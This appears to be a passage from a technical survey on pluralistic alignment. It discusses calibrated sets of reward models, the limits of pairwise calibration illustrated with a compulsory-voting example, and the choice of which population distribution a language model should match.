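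The set of reward models can stay small for the same reason that a poll need not question everyone. If a developer could copy the preferences of *k* randomly chosen raters, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4*k*). With 25 reward models, this limit is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set whose size is proportional to 1/error always exists, but that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even with complete data on raters' choices, unless P = NP.

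In practice, they add reward models one at a time, training each to correct the errors that remain. They built sets of up to eight reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using four datasets. Two to four reward models were enough to match raters' votes better than any single model that always picks the same response in a pair. Improvement levelled off at around six.

Halpern and colleagues had the reward models rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed. They did not train a language model on each reward model. It is still unknown whether a mixture of fully trained models would produce answers in the right proportions.

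They also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme preferences without losing too much calibration. This result is of little help on closely divided questions. If every pair of responses splits raters 60–40, even the most popular reward model disagrees with 40% of them, and a reward model counts as extreme only if it disagrees with at least twice that share, or 80%. No reward model can disagree with more than 60% of raters here, so none would qualify. The minority's view therefore stays in the set, but developers also can't use the theorem to screen out an objectionable view.

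A model can match a population's preferences between every pair of responses and still not match people's first choices. Suppose raters rank three responses on compulsory voting: one against, one in favour and a compromise.

| Raters | Against first | Compromise first | In favour first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rank them against, compromise, in favour; half the reverse | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| All six possible rankings are equally common | 33% | 33% | 33% |

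In both populations, every pair of responses splits raters 50–50. A set of reward models calibrated on the first population could therefore behave like the second, and offer the compromise a third of the time even though nobody in the first population ranks it top. To tell the populations apart, developers would have to ask raters for full rankings or for their favourite among several responses.

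*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also cited by Dierking and colleagues, sets out population-proportional alignment as an axiom. It requires a language model to express each opinion with a probability that follows the share of raters who hold it. This is closer to what a survey tool needs than agreement on pairwise comparisons. But pairwise comparisons alone may fit several populations, as in the table, and then no method can guarantee the right proportions.

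### Deciding what to match

A model that matches a population repeats the population's prejudices as often as people express them. If 60% of a population would deny a minority equal rights, a calibrated model gives that answer 60% of the time. The model should do this when a researcher is using it to study prejudice, because a simulation that hid the prejudice would be misleading, but that reason does not apply to an assistant that millions of people consult.

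Filtering out a harmful view moves the model less far from the population when few people hold that view. Removing a view that 60% of people hold and scaling up the rest puts the model at a base-2 Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.63 from the population, compared with 0.23 when only 10% hold it. A developer that filters answers should publish the new distribution as a pluralism target and explain the reasons for it. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether companies can offer well-calibrated models while maintaining safety constraints.

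None of these methods can determine what the target should be. With SDM, the developer writes the target down. With survey training, the choice of survey can matter as much as the choice of method, even though the approach appears more objective. For example, Pew's two surveys on compulsory voting differed so much that a model trained on one would be badly calibrated against the other. The raters behind a set of reward models are also a population, but they are usually not a random sample of any public.

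Halpern and colleagues write that pairwise calibration may not suit highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or even a refusal is often safer. They add, however, that neutral wording can conceal bias and that too many refusals make a model less useful. A range of views remains the better default on such issues for an assistant answering individual users. The methods in this section are better suited to tools that simulate respondents, where developers can name the survey, state its date and wording, and retrain or recalibrate when opinion changes.
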